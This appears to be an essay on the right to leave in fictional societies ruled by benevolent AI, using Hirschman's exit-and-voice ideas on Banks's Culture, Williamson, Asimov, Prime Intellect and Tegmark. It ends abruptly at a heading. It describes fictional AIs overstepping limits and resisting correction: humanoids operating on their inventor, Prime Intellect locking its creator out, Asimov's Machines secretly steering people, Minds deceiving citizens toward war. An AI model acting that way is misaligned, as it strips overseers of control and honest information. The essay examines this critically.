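# The Right to Leave in Fictional Societies Run by Benevolent AI

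## Exit, voice and loyalty, and what benevolent AI rule means

The right to leave is the freedom to withdraw from a society, or from the authority that governs it. Many science fiction stories imagine a society run by an artificial intelligence that is far more capable than any human and kind to the people in its care, but they differ on whether those people may leave. In the novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, people can leave the Culture, an interstellar society in which superhuman AIs called Minds run the ships and habitats. In other authors' stories, equally well-meaning machines let nobody leave.

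In a society run by a benevolent AI, a machine might set taxes, settle disputes and decide where to build new towns, all better than the ministers it replaced. A citizen who cannot name any wrong it has done to her or anyone else may still want to leave. Should the machine let her go? If it does, do she and the neighbours who stay govern themselves, or do they only have a good ruler they are free to leave?

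People usually defend the right to leave because it lets the persecuted escape bad rulers. The carpenter is not persecuted, so if the right matters in her case, it must matter for some other reason. Fiction is useful here because an author can stipulate that the ruler is kind and competent, then work out the consequences in the lives of particular characters. But a novel is not evidence of what a real AI would do, since the AI in it is kind only because the author made it so.

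### Hirschman's railway

The vocabulary for comparing these stories comes from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which is about what happens when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. Members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change things by complaint, protest or vote, which he called voice. In his words, voice runs "all the way from faint grumbling to violent protest".

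The idea grew out of a puzzle he had met in Nigeria in the 1960s. The railway there carried groundnuts from the north to ports some 800 miles away. A railway ought to beat lorries at carrying heavy cargo over a long distance, yet lorries were taking the trade. An economist would expect the competition to make the railway improve, but it stayed bad for years.

Hirschman explained why losing customers did not force the railway to improve. When the service got worse, shippers who could switch to lorries did so. The lost revenue would have hurt a private firm, but the managers of a public railway could count on the treasury to cover it. Angry customers with no other way to move their crop might have frightened the managers by pestering ministers and newspapers, but the angriest customers had already switched to lorries. Hirschman concluded that the railway might have run better as a monopoly,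 with its customers locked in and ready to "raise hell".

Hirschman thought the same thing could happen wherever a service declines and a better but more expensive substitute is available. To illustrate his mechanism with invented figures, suppose a state school gets worse, and a private school that teaches as well as the state school once did costs 3,000 a year more. A parent who would pay 5,000 to spare a child the decline moves the child, while a parent who would pay only 1,000 does not. The parent who leaves is the one who noticed and minded the decline most, and who could have told the head teacher exactly what had gone wrong. A fall in quality may therefore drive away first the customers who cared most about the product, whereas a rise in price tends to drive away first those who cared least.

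Exit can weaken voice, and rulers have sometimes used this deliberately. Hirschman observed that Latin American governments had long encouraged their opponents to go abroad, and he suggested that the region's generous practice of asylum could almost be considered a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". An open border can be an easy way to get rid of critics, even though it looks like a concession.

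Exit can also strengthen voice. In the 1970 book, Hirschman argued that although an easy exit makes people less willing to speak up, a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. In 1993 he returned to the subject to explain events in East Germany, where exit and voice had reinforced each other. As more people left the country in 1989, others who wanted to stay went into the streets to demand change, some chanting "We're staying here". Because exit's tendency to weaken voice has known exceptions, anyone who applies the idea to a new case has to ask which effect exit would have there.

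Loyalty plays a smaller part in Hirschman's book than exit and voice. He uses the word for the attachment that makes a member stay and speak up when leaving would be easier. It delays exit, so the people who care most are still there when the arguing starts. Loyalty also presupposes the option to leave, since it makes little sense to praise people for staying when they had to. The political theorist Brian Barry complained in 1974 that loyalty was an "ad hoc equation-filler" that Hirschman could adjust to fit any outcome. He also pointed out that Hirschman had merged two separate choices, whether to leave and whether to speak. A member can leave noisily or stay and keep quiet. Staying quiet is common in real life, and a later game model of exit and voice uses "loyalty" to mean staying and accepting the loss in silence, which differs from Hirschman's meaning.

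According to *The Essential Hirschman*, an anthology of his essays, most of the 1970 book dealt with consumer behaviour, and its implications for the state were unclear. The carpenter's case raises another difficulty, because Hirschman's shippers and parents react to a decline, and nothing in her society has declined. She objects to who decides, and better service would not answer that objection. The drain of voice still seems likely to apply to her. If those who mind most about being ruled leave first, fewer of the people who remain will be inclined to raise the matter.

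### Three kinds of exit

Hirschman's term "exit" covers any withdrawal from a ruler or organisation by someone who might have tried to change it instead. It helps to separate three kinds of withdrawal from a society under AI rule, because a story may allow one and forbid another.

Individual departure is one person leaving a society for another, as when a nurse in Manila takes a job in Dublin. She needs a country that will admit her, and when she arrives she lives under rules that other people made. Leaving changes who governs her but does not by itself give her a part in governing.

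In secession, a group leaves together and governs itself. In a 1978 essay, Hirschman discussed small stateless societies in which one party to a quarrel would split off and settle elsewhere. Secession is harder than leaving alone because it requires companions, a place to go, and enough skill and equipment to live there, but the people who secede get to make their own rules. An AI ruler might let one person emigrate but hesitate to give ten thousand people a valley, particularly if some of them are children.

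Refusal in place is the least conspicuous kind. The person stays but declines the AI's advice, monitoring or care. It needs no other country and no companions, and the refuser keeps home, friends and language. But it is always partial. Hirschman noticed that a parent who takes a child out of the state school still has to live in a town where most people went to it. In the same way, the carpenter can turn off the AI's medical advice but must still live under its treaties and its plan for the river.

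### Rule, advice and self-government

Benevolent AI rule means that one or more AIs make, or can override, a society's main collective decisions and aim at the good of the people they rule. These decisions cover law, defence and the division of resources, but not matters like the timing of traffic lights. Benevolence describes the ruler's purpose, so a benevolent ruler can still make mistakes or hold a view of the good that its subjects reject. The power to override is the most important part of the definition. An AI that lets an elected council handle everything, and steps in once in forty years when the council is about to start a war, still rules, because the council's decisions stand only if the AI allows them.

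An AI that only advises people does not rule them, however clever it is. It may draft the whole budget, but the draft binds nobody until people adopt it. An AI is a ruler if it can override people's refusal, even if it rarely does so.

The test is hard to apply in some cases. A parliament might pass every budget an AI proposes for forty years. Formally, the AI is giving advice, but if the parliament has never refused a budget, it is hard to know whether a refusal would still stand. By then, its members may no longer understand the budget well enough to write another. Such an arrangement counts as advice in this report for as long as a refusal would hold, but it can turn into rule without anyone choosing it.

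Self-government here means that the members of a society have final control over its common decisions. They can hand the water supply to engineers and the courts to judges, or either to a machine, provided they can take the job back. Being left alone is not enough for self-government, since the carpenter may choose her work, friends and religion without interference and still have no say in whether the new town gets built.

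This definition makes it harder to argue that an open door is enough for self-government, since leaving a society does not give a person control over its decisions. But a defender of the open door can reply that people who secede gain full control over a society of their own, or that a ruler who fears departures will do what the members want. They can also reject the definition and say that people govern themselves when they live under rules they have accepted and could refuse. Political philosophers disagree about what self-government is, and some emphasize consent more than control.

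### Three positions and three questions

People who think about benevolent AI rule, in fiction and outside it, tend towards one of three positions.

- The exit may be closed: if the machine really does rule well, it may stop people from leaving when leaving would badly harm them or others.
- The exit is enough: people who are free to go and choose to stay have accepted the machine's rule, and self-government asks for nothing more.
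- Only a say is enough: an open door protects those who use it, but people govern themselves only if they control the decisions they live under.

Much of the disagreement between them comes down to whether leaving puts any pressure on the ruler. The Nigerian railway shows that it may not, because its managers could lose customers without losing anything they cared about. The pressure depends on how much a ruler needs its subjects to stay and cooperate. Kings needed taxpayers and soldiers, but a machine that grows the food and staffs the hospitals may need nobody, so the carpenter's departure may do it no material harm. A benevolent ruler would presumably still care that she was unhappy enough to go, but it would then be responding out of concern for her, not because her leaving forced it to. If departures do constrain the ruler, an open exit gives subjects some of the power of a vote, and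 the second and third positions move closer together.

The positions also differ on whether the choice to leave is real. A right to leave means little to someone whom leaving would ruin, and leaving a very good society means giving up a great deal, almost by definition. The carpenter would lose its medicine, its safety and most of the people she knows. She would also lose knowledge, including the machine's own account of life outside, which may be the only account she has. Having much to lose does not make the choice unreal, since people leave comfortable homes for good reasons every day. But it makes it harder to infer from her staying that she agreed, and the case for relying on exit alone depends on that inference. Those who would close the exit can use the same facts to argue that someone who gives up so much cannot have understood what she was doing.

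The right to leave also needs someone to enforce it when others stand in the way. The nurse in Manila relies on courts, laws and a foreign state willing to let her in. Under AI rule, the most powerful party is usually the AI itself, and an AI that can enforce the carpenter's right against everyone else can also withdraw it. She therefore needs someone other than the AI who can reopen the border if the AI closes it.

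## How people leave or refuse the Culture in Iain M. Banks's novels

The Culture has no border for a ruler to close. Most of its thirty trillion people live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across that circle a star and can each hold perhaps fifty billion people. Many others live on ships, and few live on planets. Banks wrote nine novels and a handful of shorter stories about this society between 1987 and 2012. Several of them follow someone who has left it, though leaving is easiest for people who go in groups of several million.

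### Ballots, Hubs and ships

*A few notes on The Culture*, Banks's 1994 essay on the background to the novels, gives the fullest account of who decides what. Every starship has a Mind. Almost every Orbital has a controlling AI, often a Mind, in a Hub at the centre of the ring, and the Hub runs the transport, factories and repairs. People work only if they enjoy it. Starships don't need humans, and Banks describes the status of the people on board as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". No written law tells people how to behave, but those who behave badly stop being invited to parties.

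Anyone in the Culture may propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. If a question concerns only part of a habitat, everyone who can reasonably claim that the outcome affects them may vote. A Hub or another supervising machine usually carries out the decision and monitors the results. Humans take turns as liaison officers and have little executive power, partly because the Culture tries to keep power away from anyone who wants it. Banks writes that power is spread so widely that each person holds very little of it.

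Ordinary people therefore have a formal say in many matters, but they rely on machines to carry out their decisions. If a town votes for a new lake, the Hub digs it, and the town has no public works department to do the job if the Hub declines. The essay describes no case of a Hub refusing, and perhaps none ever would. Whether such votes amount to self-government is open to dispute, but the Minds run everything and could override a vote if they chose to, which is enough to make the Culture a case of benevolent AI rule.

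Passengers on Culture ships have about as much formal say as hotel guests. A Mind is to its ship what a brain is to a body, so there is little to vote on, though Banks says even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when someone suggests a detour to watch a supernova or a bit more parkland. He treats this comically in "The State of the Art", a 1989 novella about a Culture ship that visits Earth in 1977, in which a crew member named Li runs for captain. Eruditorum Press' *Cultural Marxism 4* recounts that Li serves his shipmates dishes grown from the cells of Idi Amin, Pinochet and Nixon, and promises to destroy the planet because it is silly and boring. The campaign can only be a joke because, as Banks told the researcher Jude Roberts in an email interview (2014), a Culture ship is not there for anyone to command in the *Star Trek* manner.

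### The Peace Faction and other breakaways

The largest departure in the series followed a vote on whether to go to war. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987) the Culture is fighting the Idirans, an expansionist and intensely religious species. The Idirans posed no immediate threat to the Culture, but its people chose to fight, largely because they could not have gone on enjoying themselves while the Idirans overran everyone else. Ships and habitats voted separately, and the minority that voted against war declared itself neutral and became known as the Peace Faction.

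Banks's Peace Faction included millions of ships, hundreds of Orbitals and whole star systems, and he mentions no attempt to stop any of them from leaving. After the war many of its members stayed out, saying they would not rejoin a Culture that refused to renounce force in future. Hirschman would have recognised this as a boycott, which he placed on the border between exit and voice because the people who leave also say what would bring them back.

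The majority did not give way. Hirschman's worry that exit weakens voice seems to apply here, since every Orbital that left over the war removed its pacifists from the next vote. Eight centuries later, in *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture is still meddling in other societies, and one attempt to break up a caste system has set off a civil war that killed billions. The people most likely to object had left, but it would be too much to blame the war on their absence, because Contact, the organisation that deals with other civilisations, arranged the meddling in secret and without a public vote.

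Other groups have drifted away for other reasons, and Banks came to call the whole fringe the Ulterior. The Zetetic Elench explore in the hope of being changed by what they find, while Contact generally hopes to change the societies it meets. In *Excession* (1996) the Elench are still the Culture's technological equals. The AhForgetIt Tendency gets much less space in the books, but its name suggests people who had tired of the Culture's sense of duty. Membership of the Culture is vague, and a person can leave, come back, or claim to be eighty per cent Culture.

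A habitat that secedes keeps its Mind. After the vote, the same Hub ran the same trains on a neutral Orbital, and its residents had escaped only a decision made by other Culture citizens, which was what they wanted. Secession would not satisfy the carpenter, who objects to having a machine decide at all. To avoid that, a group would need a planet, or a ship without a Mind, and in the essay such ships appear only as status symbols for people who dream of ruling a backward world.

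### The argument from space

Banks treats his explanation of why habitats can break away as one of the founding ideas of the series. A ship or habitat has to produce nearly everything it needs, so a state or company that claims to own it has a weak hold over the people inside. A state can surround a rebellious enclave on a planet and starve it out, but rebels in space may be able to move.

The owner could still destroy the habitats, because vacuum makes them fragile, but it would lose whatever they might have contributed to its economy. It could also destroy one to frighten the rest. Banks thinks this usually backfires, and that a state that kills its hundred rebels will find two or three hundred by the end of the day. He admits that his history could most easily have gone the other way at this point, and he assumes that the repressive side has won before, but the rebels need to win only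 once.

People inside a habitat depend on one another and on shared machinery for the air they breathe. Banks expects this to make them cooperative at home and casual in their relations with outsiders, an arrangement he calls "socialism within, anarchy without".

Banks's argument is a fairly persuasive account of how the Culture escaped its parent states nine thousand years ago, but it does less to explain why the Culture lets its own members go. In the argument, the owner of a habitat doesn't attack it because the owner wants something from it. The Culture has no such reason to hold back, since machines do its work and it builds its Orbitals from comets and dust. Distance would not protect a breakaway group for long either, given that a single ship in *Excession* secretly builds 80,000 warships. The Peace Faction was able to leave because the rest of the Culture was unwilling to stop it.

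Banks's premises imply that leaving would mostly be harder on a single planet than in space. He thinks that states flourish on the ground because they can surround territory, and a valley cannot fly off. Its water comes from a river that begins somewhere else, and it shares its weather and diseases with everyone around it. A benevolent AI would probably not besiege the valley, but it would still govern the land on every side, and any arrangement the valley made would need the AI's cooperation. Secession does happen on Earth, but Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905 without a war because the Swedes decided against fighting one. A society on a single planet under a far stronger AI would always depend on that kind of restraint, with no other power to turn to if the AI changed its mind.

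Space also makes leaving easier for a habitat than for a single person. A villager who falls out with her neighbours can leave on foot, but an Orbital resident needs a ship, and Minds control the ships. This hardly matters in the Culture, where up to a tenth of the population may be travelling at any time and lifts are easy to find, though the traveller still depends on the Minds' goodwill.

### Leaving alone

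An individual who leaves the Culture faces stricter terms than the Peace Faction did, whose seceding Orbitals kept their Hubs and factories. Someone who renounces the Culture for another civilisation loses access to its technology and takes almost nothing with them. Contact supervises the arrival to make sure the newcomer does not start with too great an advantage over the locals, and it can interfere later.

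Banks gives these terms in a passage about megalomaniacs, which helps explain them. The Culture diverts most of its would-be emperors into elaborate games. One who owns a ship may fly off to set himself up as a god on some backward planet, but Contact is free to follow him and stop him from harming anyone. A few refuse the games and move to a civilisation that offers the rewards they want. Contact would understandably want to watch them, since one person with Culture medicine and a couple of drones could take over a small kingdom. But Banks offers no easier terms for people with harmless motives, so the carpenter would presumably leave on the same conditions as a would-be emperor.

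Contact's supervision of a person who leaves protects the people she settles among, who never agreed to receive a neighbour with such advantages. That is a better reason for it than protecting her from her own choice. Its effect on her is harder to defend. If she left to escape the Minds' authority, she has not fully done so, because Contact may still intervene whenever it sees fit, and the essay sets no date after which it must stop.

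In these stories, the Culture protects its people unevenly once they live outside it. In "A Gift from the Culture" (1987), criminals press a self-exiled man into shooting down a starship with a Culture gun. They need him because the gun works only for someone with Culture genes, which he could not give up with the rest of his technology. Whatever supervision he is under does not save him. *Inversions* (1998) seems to place a Culture agent and a Culture emigrant on a roughly medieval planet. The agent is a physician whose enemies die in ways that nobody can explain, while the emigrant is a bodyguard who has to rely on his sword.

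Contact can also relax the terms for people who have helped it. Genar-Hofoen, the main human character in *Excession*, prefers the company of an alien species called the Affront. In return for his help with an errand, the Minds give him an Affront body so that he can live among the Affront. This suggests that the Minds have some control over the terms on which people leave the Culture.

### Linter

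In "The State of the Art", Dervley Linter makes the most thorough departure from the Culture in the series. He is visiting Earth on the *Arbitrary*, whose crew disagree about the planet. Diziet Sma wants the Culture to intervene and improve it, and Li would rather drop a small black hole into its core. Linter wants to stay and live as a human being. He has his Culture abilities removed, which Yee (2000), in *The State of the Art*, describes as having his body crippled to be more like the locals.

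People in the Culture normally live for 350 to 400 years, most of them in what we would think of as their mid-twenties. They can switch off pain and recover from wounds that would kill anyone else, and most have glands that release mood-altering drugs on command. These traits are part of the body, so someone who left could lose access to Culture technology and still keep them. If Linter had kept them, he would have been the only man in Paris who barely aged. By having them removed, he gave up the advantage that Contact worries about and went further than the essay's terms seem to require.

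Fantasy Literature's *The State of the Art by Iain M. Banks* treats the novella as a contrast between a human life, with all its pain and sorrow, and a post-human existence. Linter sees it in roughly the same way. The Culture has done him no wrong, and in this he is like the carpenter. But she wants a part in shared decisions, and he gains no more control over them by staying on Earth. He becomes a resident of a city whose laws other people make, on a planet where a great many people have no say at all.

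Linter also understands his choice about as well as anyone could. He grew up in the Culture and came to Earth with a team sent to study it, so he can compare the two lives from experience. Sma tries and fails to talk him out of it, and the ship lets him go ahead. Later, robbers stab him in New York and he dies, probably of a wound that his old body would have survived.

Someone who thinks a wise ruler may forbid people to leave could rest the whole case on Linter's death in the robbery, because a machine that cared about him could have kept him alive for centuries by refusing his request. A defender of the right to leave would answer that the risk was part of what he chose, and that refusing him because of it would deny him a human life. Banks leaves room for both readings, and the robbery cannot settle the question because he invented it. The defence is weaker on the lack of a way back.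 The *Arbitrary*'s Mind decides against contact and keeps Earth as a control group, so that the Culture can compare a planet it left alone with those it interfered with. If Linter had lived and regretted his choice at sixty, he would therefore have had nobody to tell.

### Refusing in place

Most people who dislike some part of Culture life can refuse it without leaving. Banks writes that "nothing in the Culture is compulsory", and the examples mostly support this. Some people keep their bodies close to the basic human kind for aesthetic or philosophical reasons. As Banks told Roberts, "not everybody has the full works", and not everybody uses what they have. Some decline to store a backup copy of their personality and accept that a fatal fall from a mountain will be final. On the same principle, nobody has to take a neural lace, the brain implant that links a person to the Minds and can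 record her thoughts. Others go into Storage, a suspended sleep, and ask the Culture to wake them in a century or when something interesting happens. Machines refuse things too. An old drone in *Consider Phlebas* will not have the coloured fields fitted that would let others read its moods.

Refusing to be watched is harder. The critic Alan Jacobs, in The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (2009), describes Minds that monitor every inhabitant to keep them content. Citizens can tell a Mind to leave them alone and stop monitoring their conversations, and Jacobs says the Minds appear to comply, "at least temporarily". His doubt is reasonable, because a citizen can only check by asking the Mind that was doing the monitoring.

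The novels give some grounds for trusting Minds to respect a refusal. Minds could read human thoughts, but custom forbids it, and they follow the custom even when breaking it would be very convenient. In *Look to Windward*, an enemy agent carries a bomb inside his head to a Culture Orbital, and the plot works only because the Hub will not look there. The Hub discovers the bomb by other means. The disapproval of other Minds keeps them to the custom. When the ship *Grey Area* breaks it in *Excession*, the others shun the ship, but it keeps its hull and its powers, and no human could have taken them away.

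Banks also thinks that easy refusal helps the Culture govern itself better, and his reasoning is close to Hirschman's. People there can change sex over about a year, just by wanting to. If the society treated one sex worse, more people would become the other, and the imbalance would create pressure until the treatment evened out. Similarly, if everyone chose to spend their days drugged, it would be a sign that ordinary life needed improving. Economists expect exits to work this way. The managers of the Nigerian railway ignored similar signals. Banks's version works because someone in the Culture notices and cares, though with the drugs he says only that "one would hope" so.

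A person who commits murder in the Culture can refuse the treatment she is offered, but she cannot refuse a slap-drone, a small intelligent machine that follows her for the rest of her life to make sure she never kills again. Violent people who have not killed get milder versions of this response. Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games* (1988), explains to a foreigner that the drone also has a social effect, because few people want to invite a murderer and her drone to a party.

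The punishment is mild and meant to protect others, so most defenders of liberty would accept it. It is also far less restrictive than prison. But Banks describes no way to contest it. The society in his essay has no courts or laws, and he does not say who would decide whether an accused person is dangerous or who would hear her appeal.

A slap-drone can also follow a person outside the Culture. In *Surface Detail* (2010), a young woman named Lededje, whom Culture technology has brought back to life, wants to go home and kill the man who murdered her. The ship looking after her will help her get home but plans to send a slap-drone with her. She avoids this by finding a warship with fewer scruples to take her instead. One Mind tries to restrain her and another helps her evade the restraint, which suggests how much a person's freedom in the Culture depends on which Mind she is dealing with.

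### A war without a vote

The ballot on the Idiran War gave dissenters an occasion to leave, but in *Excession* a group of Minds tries to start a war without a ballot. An impossibly old black sphere appears at the edge of Culture space, and a loose committee of Minds, the Interesting Times Gang, takes charge of the response. Some of its members also want to stop the Affront, who routinely torture subject peoples and their own females and young males, and they use the sphere as bait. They manoeuvre the Affront into seizing a store of mothballed Culture warships, so that the Culture will have grounds to fight. The brief war ends when the sphere vanishes.

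The plotters think they have a moral duty to end the Affront's cruelty, and many readers will have some sympathy with them. But they do not ask the citizens. Under the ballot rules, any citizen could have called a vote on whether to fight the Affront, but if the plot had worked, citizens would have voted on the basis of a story the plotters had arranged. Special Circumstances, Contact's covert branch, deceives individuals in much the same way, as when it has Gurgeh blackmailed into serving as its agent. Contact and Special Circumstances also withhold information when they fear that public pressure would push the Culture into something rash.

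Secrecy of this kind weakens people's ability to leave as well as their say in decisions, because they can't break away over a decision they don't know about. The Peace Faction could leave over the war because the Culture had voted on it openly and the faction's members knew the result.

In the novel, other Minds recognise the plot and work against it. This is to the Culture's credit, because it shows that power there is spread among many Minds that do not always agree, so a few cannot easily commit the rest. It is less reassuring for the human citizens, who do almost nothing to stop a war that might have been fought in their name.

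The novel also contains a faked departure. The *Sleeper Service*, a vast ship, appears to have left the Culture to pursue its own odd interests, and the other ships tolerate it as an Eccentric. Throughout its forty-year absence it has secretly worked for Special Circumstances, building the 80,000 warships that it brings to the crisis. This may leave readers a little less confident that the other breakaway groups are independent, though Banks gives no hint that any of them is a front.

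### Jacobs's criticism and Banks's defence

In The New Atlantis, Jacobs argues that the Minds hold all power in the Culture, partly by shaping people's characters. His best evidence is Marain, the language Minds designed to influence how its speakers think. In *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh spends months abroad speaking a harsher society's language, and a drone notices that his character is changing. When he goes back to Marain, he begins to play that society's board game in a Culture style, with authority spread across the board. Jacobs concludes that the Minds are good at managing people who speak their language and use their drugs, but much worse at predicting anyone else, which would explain the disastrous caste war in *Look to Windward*.

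If he is right, the small number of people who leave the Culture is weak evidence of how good its government is, because the Minds helped form the tastes by which people judge it. Some characters in the novels share his suspicion, describing the Culture's humans as pets and its ballots as a sham that the Minds quietly steer.

Jacobs overstates parts of this argument. He does not discuss the ballots or the Peace Faction, and a society in which millions of ships can leave over a lost vote has not left everything to its rulers, even if the ships were Minds too. He lists hormones among the things the Minds oversee, but in Banks's account people control their own drug glands. In *Consider Phlebas*, the Minds also bring Referrers, rare people whose intuition can rival a Mind's, into high-level decisions during the war.

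Banks largely concedes that Marain, the Culture's language, is biased. He told Roberts that the Culture had wanted a language free from cultural bias that would also encourage people to think clearly, rationally and even humanely, which made it "not really culturally neutral at all". He did not seem troubled by this. Every language has some slant, and he presumably thought this was a good one. But unlike most languages, Marain was deliberately designed, and its designers also run the Culture.

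Banks mainly defends the Culture against the charge of exploitation. Asked what keeps its comfort from resting on somebody else's misery, he answered that nobody could find its downtrodden masses, because machines too simple to suffer do the dirty work. He also insisted that it was no libertarian paradise, and called it "hippy commies with hyper-weapons". Because the Culture has no money, people who leave forfeit no house, savings or pension, and nobody has to stay for a wage. Banks said the Culture had got the caste war wrong but had at least admitted it, and would put the lesson into its calculations next time.

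These are good answers to the charge that the Culture lives off someone, but the carpenter was complaining about something else. Banks comes closer to her standard in his essay, where he blames the failure of planned economies on Earth on the absence of "continual, intimate and decisive participation" by ordinary citizens in setting the goals and designing the plans. Culture citizens can help set goals whenever they like, but they seem to do very little of the designing, and a supervising machine usually does the rest.

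When Banks told Roberts that technology in the Culture is "absolutely at the command of the humans", he was talking about gadgets that pester their owners, and in the same sentence he listed the Minds among those who give the commands. A person on an Orbital can therefore command the doors, trains and food machines, and so can the Hub. Banks did not say who prevails when the person and the Hub disagree.

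## AI-run societies with no way out, and the case for closing the exit

In four other imagined societies, three from fiction and one from a book of popular science, the machine does prevail, at least while its rule lasts, and nobody can escape it. Each machine closes the exit because it is trying to take care of people. None is malicious or gains from keeping them in.

### Guarded from harm

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947), a man named Underhill sells clumsy household robots in the small town of Two Rivers. One afternoon he finds a new shop with much better ones, small black humanoids controlled by a single brain on the planet Wing IV. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and in exchange for their service they ask people to sign over their property. When Underhill says he will not give up his business, the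 humanoid in his office tells him, "You have no choice, really." He protests that he would rather take care of himself, and it answers that the Prime Directive makes this impossible.

The humanoids take over the town without hurting anyone. When Underhill drives through a red light, one of them stops him and politely explains that its function is not to punish people, and that humanoids will soon drive every car because driving is too dangerous for human beings. *The Humanoids*, a Kirkus review of the story and its sequel, describes the humanoids as enforcing their directive "gently, impartially, and implacably".

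The Prime Directive orders the humanoids both to obey people and to guard them. When the two orders conflict they guard, so Underhill cannot send them away. Isaac Asimov (1950), in *I, Robot*, made this ranking explicit in his Three Laws of Robotics, which Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* compares with Williamson's directive. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The Second tells it to obey people unless that would break the First, and the Third tells it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Suppose the carpenter orders a machine with these laws to let her move somewhere with worse doctors. Standing aside would be inaction that allows harm, so the First Law overrides her order. Applied literally, the Laws would close the exit to every place more dangerous than home.

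Williamson's humanoids block all three kinds of exit. Their inventor, Sledge, rents the room above Underhill's garage. He left Wing IV nearly fifty years ago and is now 109 light-years away, yet the humanoids open their shop within days of his arrival. A group that left to found its own settlement would presumably meet them there too, since they are spreading to every inhabited planet. Refusing in place also fails because they intend to supervise everyone completely.

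Sledge built the humanoids in grief, after his own scientific discovery had led to a war that destroyed his world. He designed them so that nobody could misuse them, which now prevents him from correcting them. He and Underhill try to destroy the brain on Wing IV with a beam and fail. The humanoids then operate on Sledge, who comes back contented and remembers nothing of his former life. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, they tell him that a brain tumour had made him believe he created them. The humanoids treat objections as a symptom, and by the end Underhill is assuring them that he is perfectly happy so that they will not operate on him as well.

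Williamson told an interviewer in 1991 that the story's emotional force probably came from his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico. His mother was terrified for him and kept him too long in a crib his father had built. He remembered feeling overprotected by "people whom I couldn't hate because I loved them". Underhill finds it easier to be angry, but he too struggles to say what the humanoids have done wrong, since they want only his safety and happiness.

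### Prime Intellect's sums

Roger Williams imagined a far more permissive guardian in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel he wrote in 1994 and put online in 2002. Lawrence, a computer scientist, builds Asimov's Three Laws into an AI called Prime Intellect. After a man with a rifle opens fire on Lawrence in a television studio, Prime Intellect refuses to take part in any more live appearances that would put Lawrence at risk. Lawrence says he will order it to take part, and it replies that it cannot. He finds this annoying but also very good, because it means the Laws work.

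Prime Intellect later learns to rearrange matter at will. Soon afterwards it revives a woman named Caroline, whose heart has stopped after a drug overdose. While it works on her, it locks Lawrence out of the controls that would let him change its Laws. It then remakes the universe so that nobody can die. Nearly six hundred years later, people can have almost anything they ask for, including pain and danger, but not death or a world that Prime Intellect does not run.

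Caroline copes by dying for sport. Under a Death Contract, Prime Intellect leaves her in danger until the instant of death and then restores her. Lawrence explains how Prime Intellect decides whether to honour these contracts. For each of the Three Laws, it divides the impact of acting by the impact of not acting, and it must act if the result is below one. When Caroline changes her mind during a contract, the figure for the Second Law drops to about 1.06, so Prime Intellect rates breaking the contract as only slightly worse than ignoring her plea. Lawrence tells her that if Prime Intellect had held a slightly different opinion of her hobby, it might never have allowed the contracts. It did change its view after Caroline used one to drive an old enemy mad, and contracts now need a time limit.

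Prime Intellect never punishes Caroline for objecting. She learns that it has shut down hundreds of worlds with alien life because their inhabitants might one day threaten human beings. She spends 186 days crossing Lawrence's private planet in a home-made boat to confront him, and discovers that he can look at the controls but not change them. Together they eventually force Prime Intellect to undo its changes to the universe, leaving the two of them on an Earth without other people. If Caroline could have left by herself, she might not have needed to end the arrangement for everyone else. A ruler that closes the exit for people's own good therefore has to consider what its unhappiest subjects will try instead.

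### Advice that cannot fail

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*, Asimov describes a ruler that appears only to give advice. In 2052, four great computers called the Machines each plan the economy of one region of the Earth. According to Deseret News (2026), they have eliminated shortages, waste, famine and even unemployment. Human executives carry out the plans, though nobody forces them to. Members of the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful businessmen who hate being "the Machine's office-boy", sometimes do as they please.

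Then small things start to go wrong. World Steel overproduces, and a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects the Society of sabotage. He plans to outlaw it and make every executive swear that he is not a member.

Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, says that nobody can really disobey the Machines. Each time an executive departs from his instructions, the Machine notes by how much and adjusts its next answer to compensate. If a manager always makes a fifth less steel than the Machine asks for, it can get 100,000 tonnes by asking for 125,000, and the manager still believes he has used his own judgement.

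Since the Machines can correct for disobedience, Calvin concludes that they caused the mishaps on purpose. She thinks they have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity. Economic upheaval harms humanity, and losing the Machines would cause the worst upheaval, so they must protect themselves by removing their enemies from important jobs as gently as they can. A factory owner loses his factory but gets another post, where he can earn a living and do no harm. Byerley's ban would be harsher, and he admits it would take away some civil liberties.

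Executives can ignore the Machines' instructions, which makes the arrangement look like advice, but ignoring them changes nothing. People also cannot ask to leave the Machines' rule, because they do not know they are under it. When Byerley asked a Machine about the errors, it replied that the matter "admits of no explanation", and Calvin thinks it kept quiet because the truth would hurt people's pride. She adds that the Machines may be leading humanity towards a pastoral life or a caste society, and would rather not tell people because they would resist. Calvin admits that all this is a guess, and Asimov gives Byerley no way to check it.

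### Many sectors, one ruler

The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) sets out twelve ways that life with advanced AI might turn out. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises one of them, the "benevolent dictator", as a society in which everybody knows that the AI is in charge and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. Tegmark has a separate scenario, the "protector god", for an AI ruler that hides from its subjects.

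The dictator aims for human flourishing, and it ends crime, disease and poverty. It divides the Earth into sectors for people with different tastes, such as learning, art, religion, pleasure or wilderness, and anyone may move between them. Rules that apply everywhere forbid hurting other people, making weapons and trying to build a rival superintelligence. Those who break them go to a prison sector for retraining, unless the AI puts them to death at once. This makes it the harshest of the four machines, though it uses its harshness to protect people, and complaining breaks no rule.

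Moving between sectors is a valuable form of individual departure for anyone who dislikes the neighbours' way of life, but every sector has the same ruler. The ban on rival superintelligences also makes secession hopeless, because a group that left Tegmark's dictator, unlike the Peace Faction, would have no Minds to take along. The carpenter could choose to live among monks or painters, but she could not help decide the rules for all the sectors, wherever she lived.

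SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0* identifies the same drawback, that the AI keeps humanity from actively shaping its own future. It also stresses that Tegmark is exploring possibilities, not predicting them. In his poll, people most liked a scenario with no superintelligent AI, though none of them had experience of living under a benevolent dictator.

### Why a wise ruler might refuse

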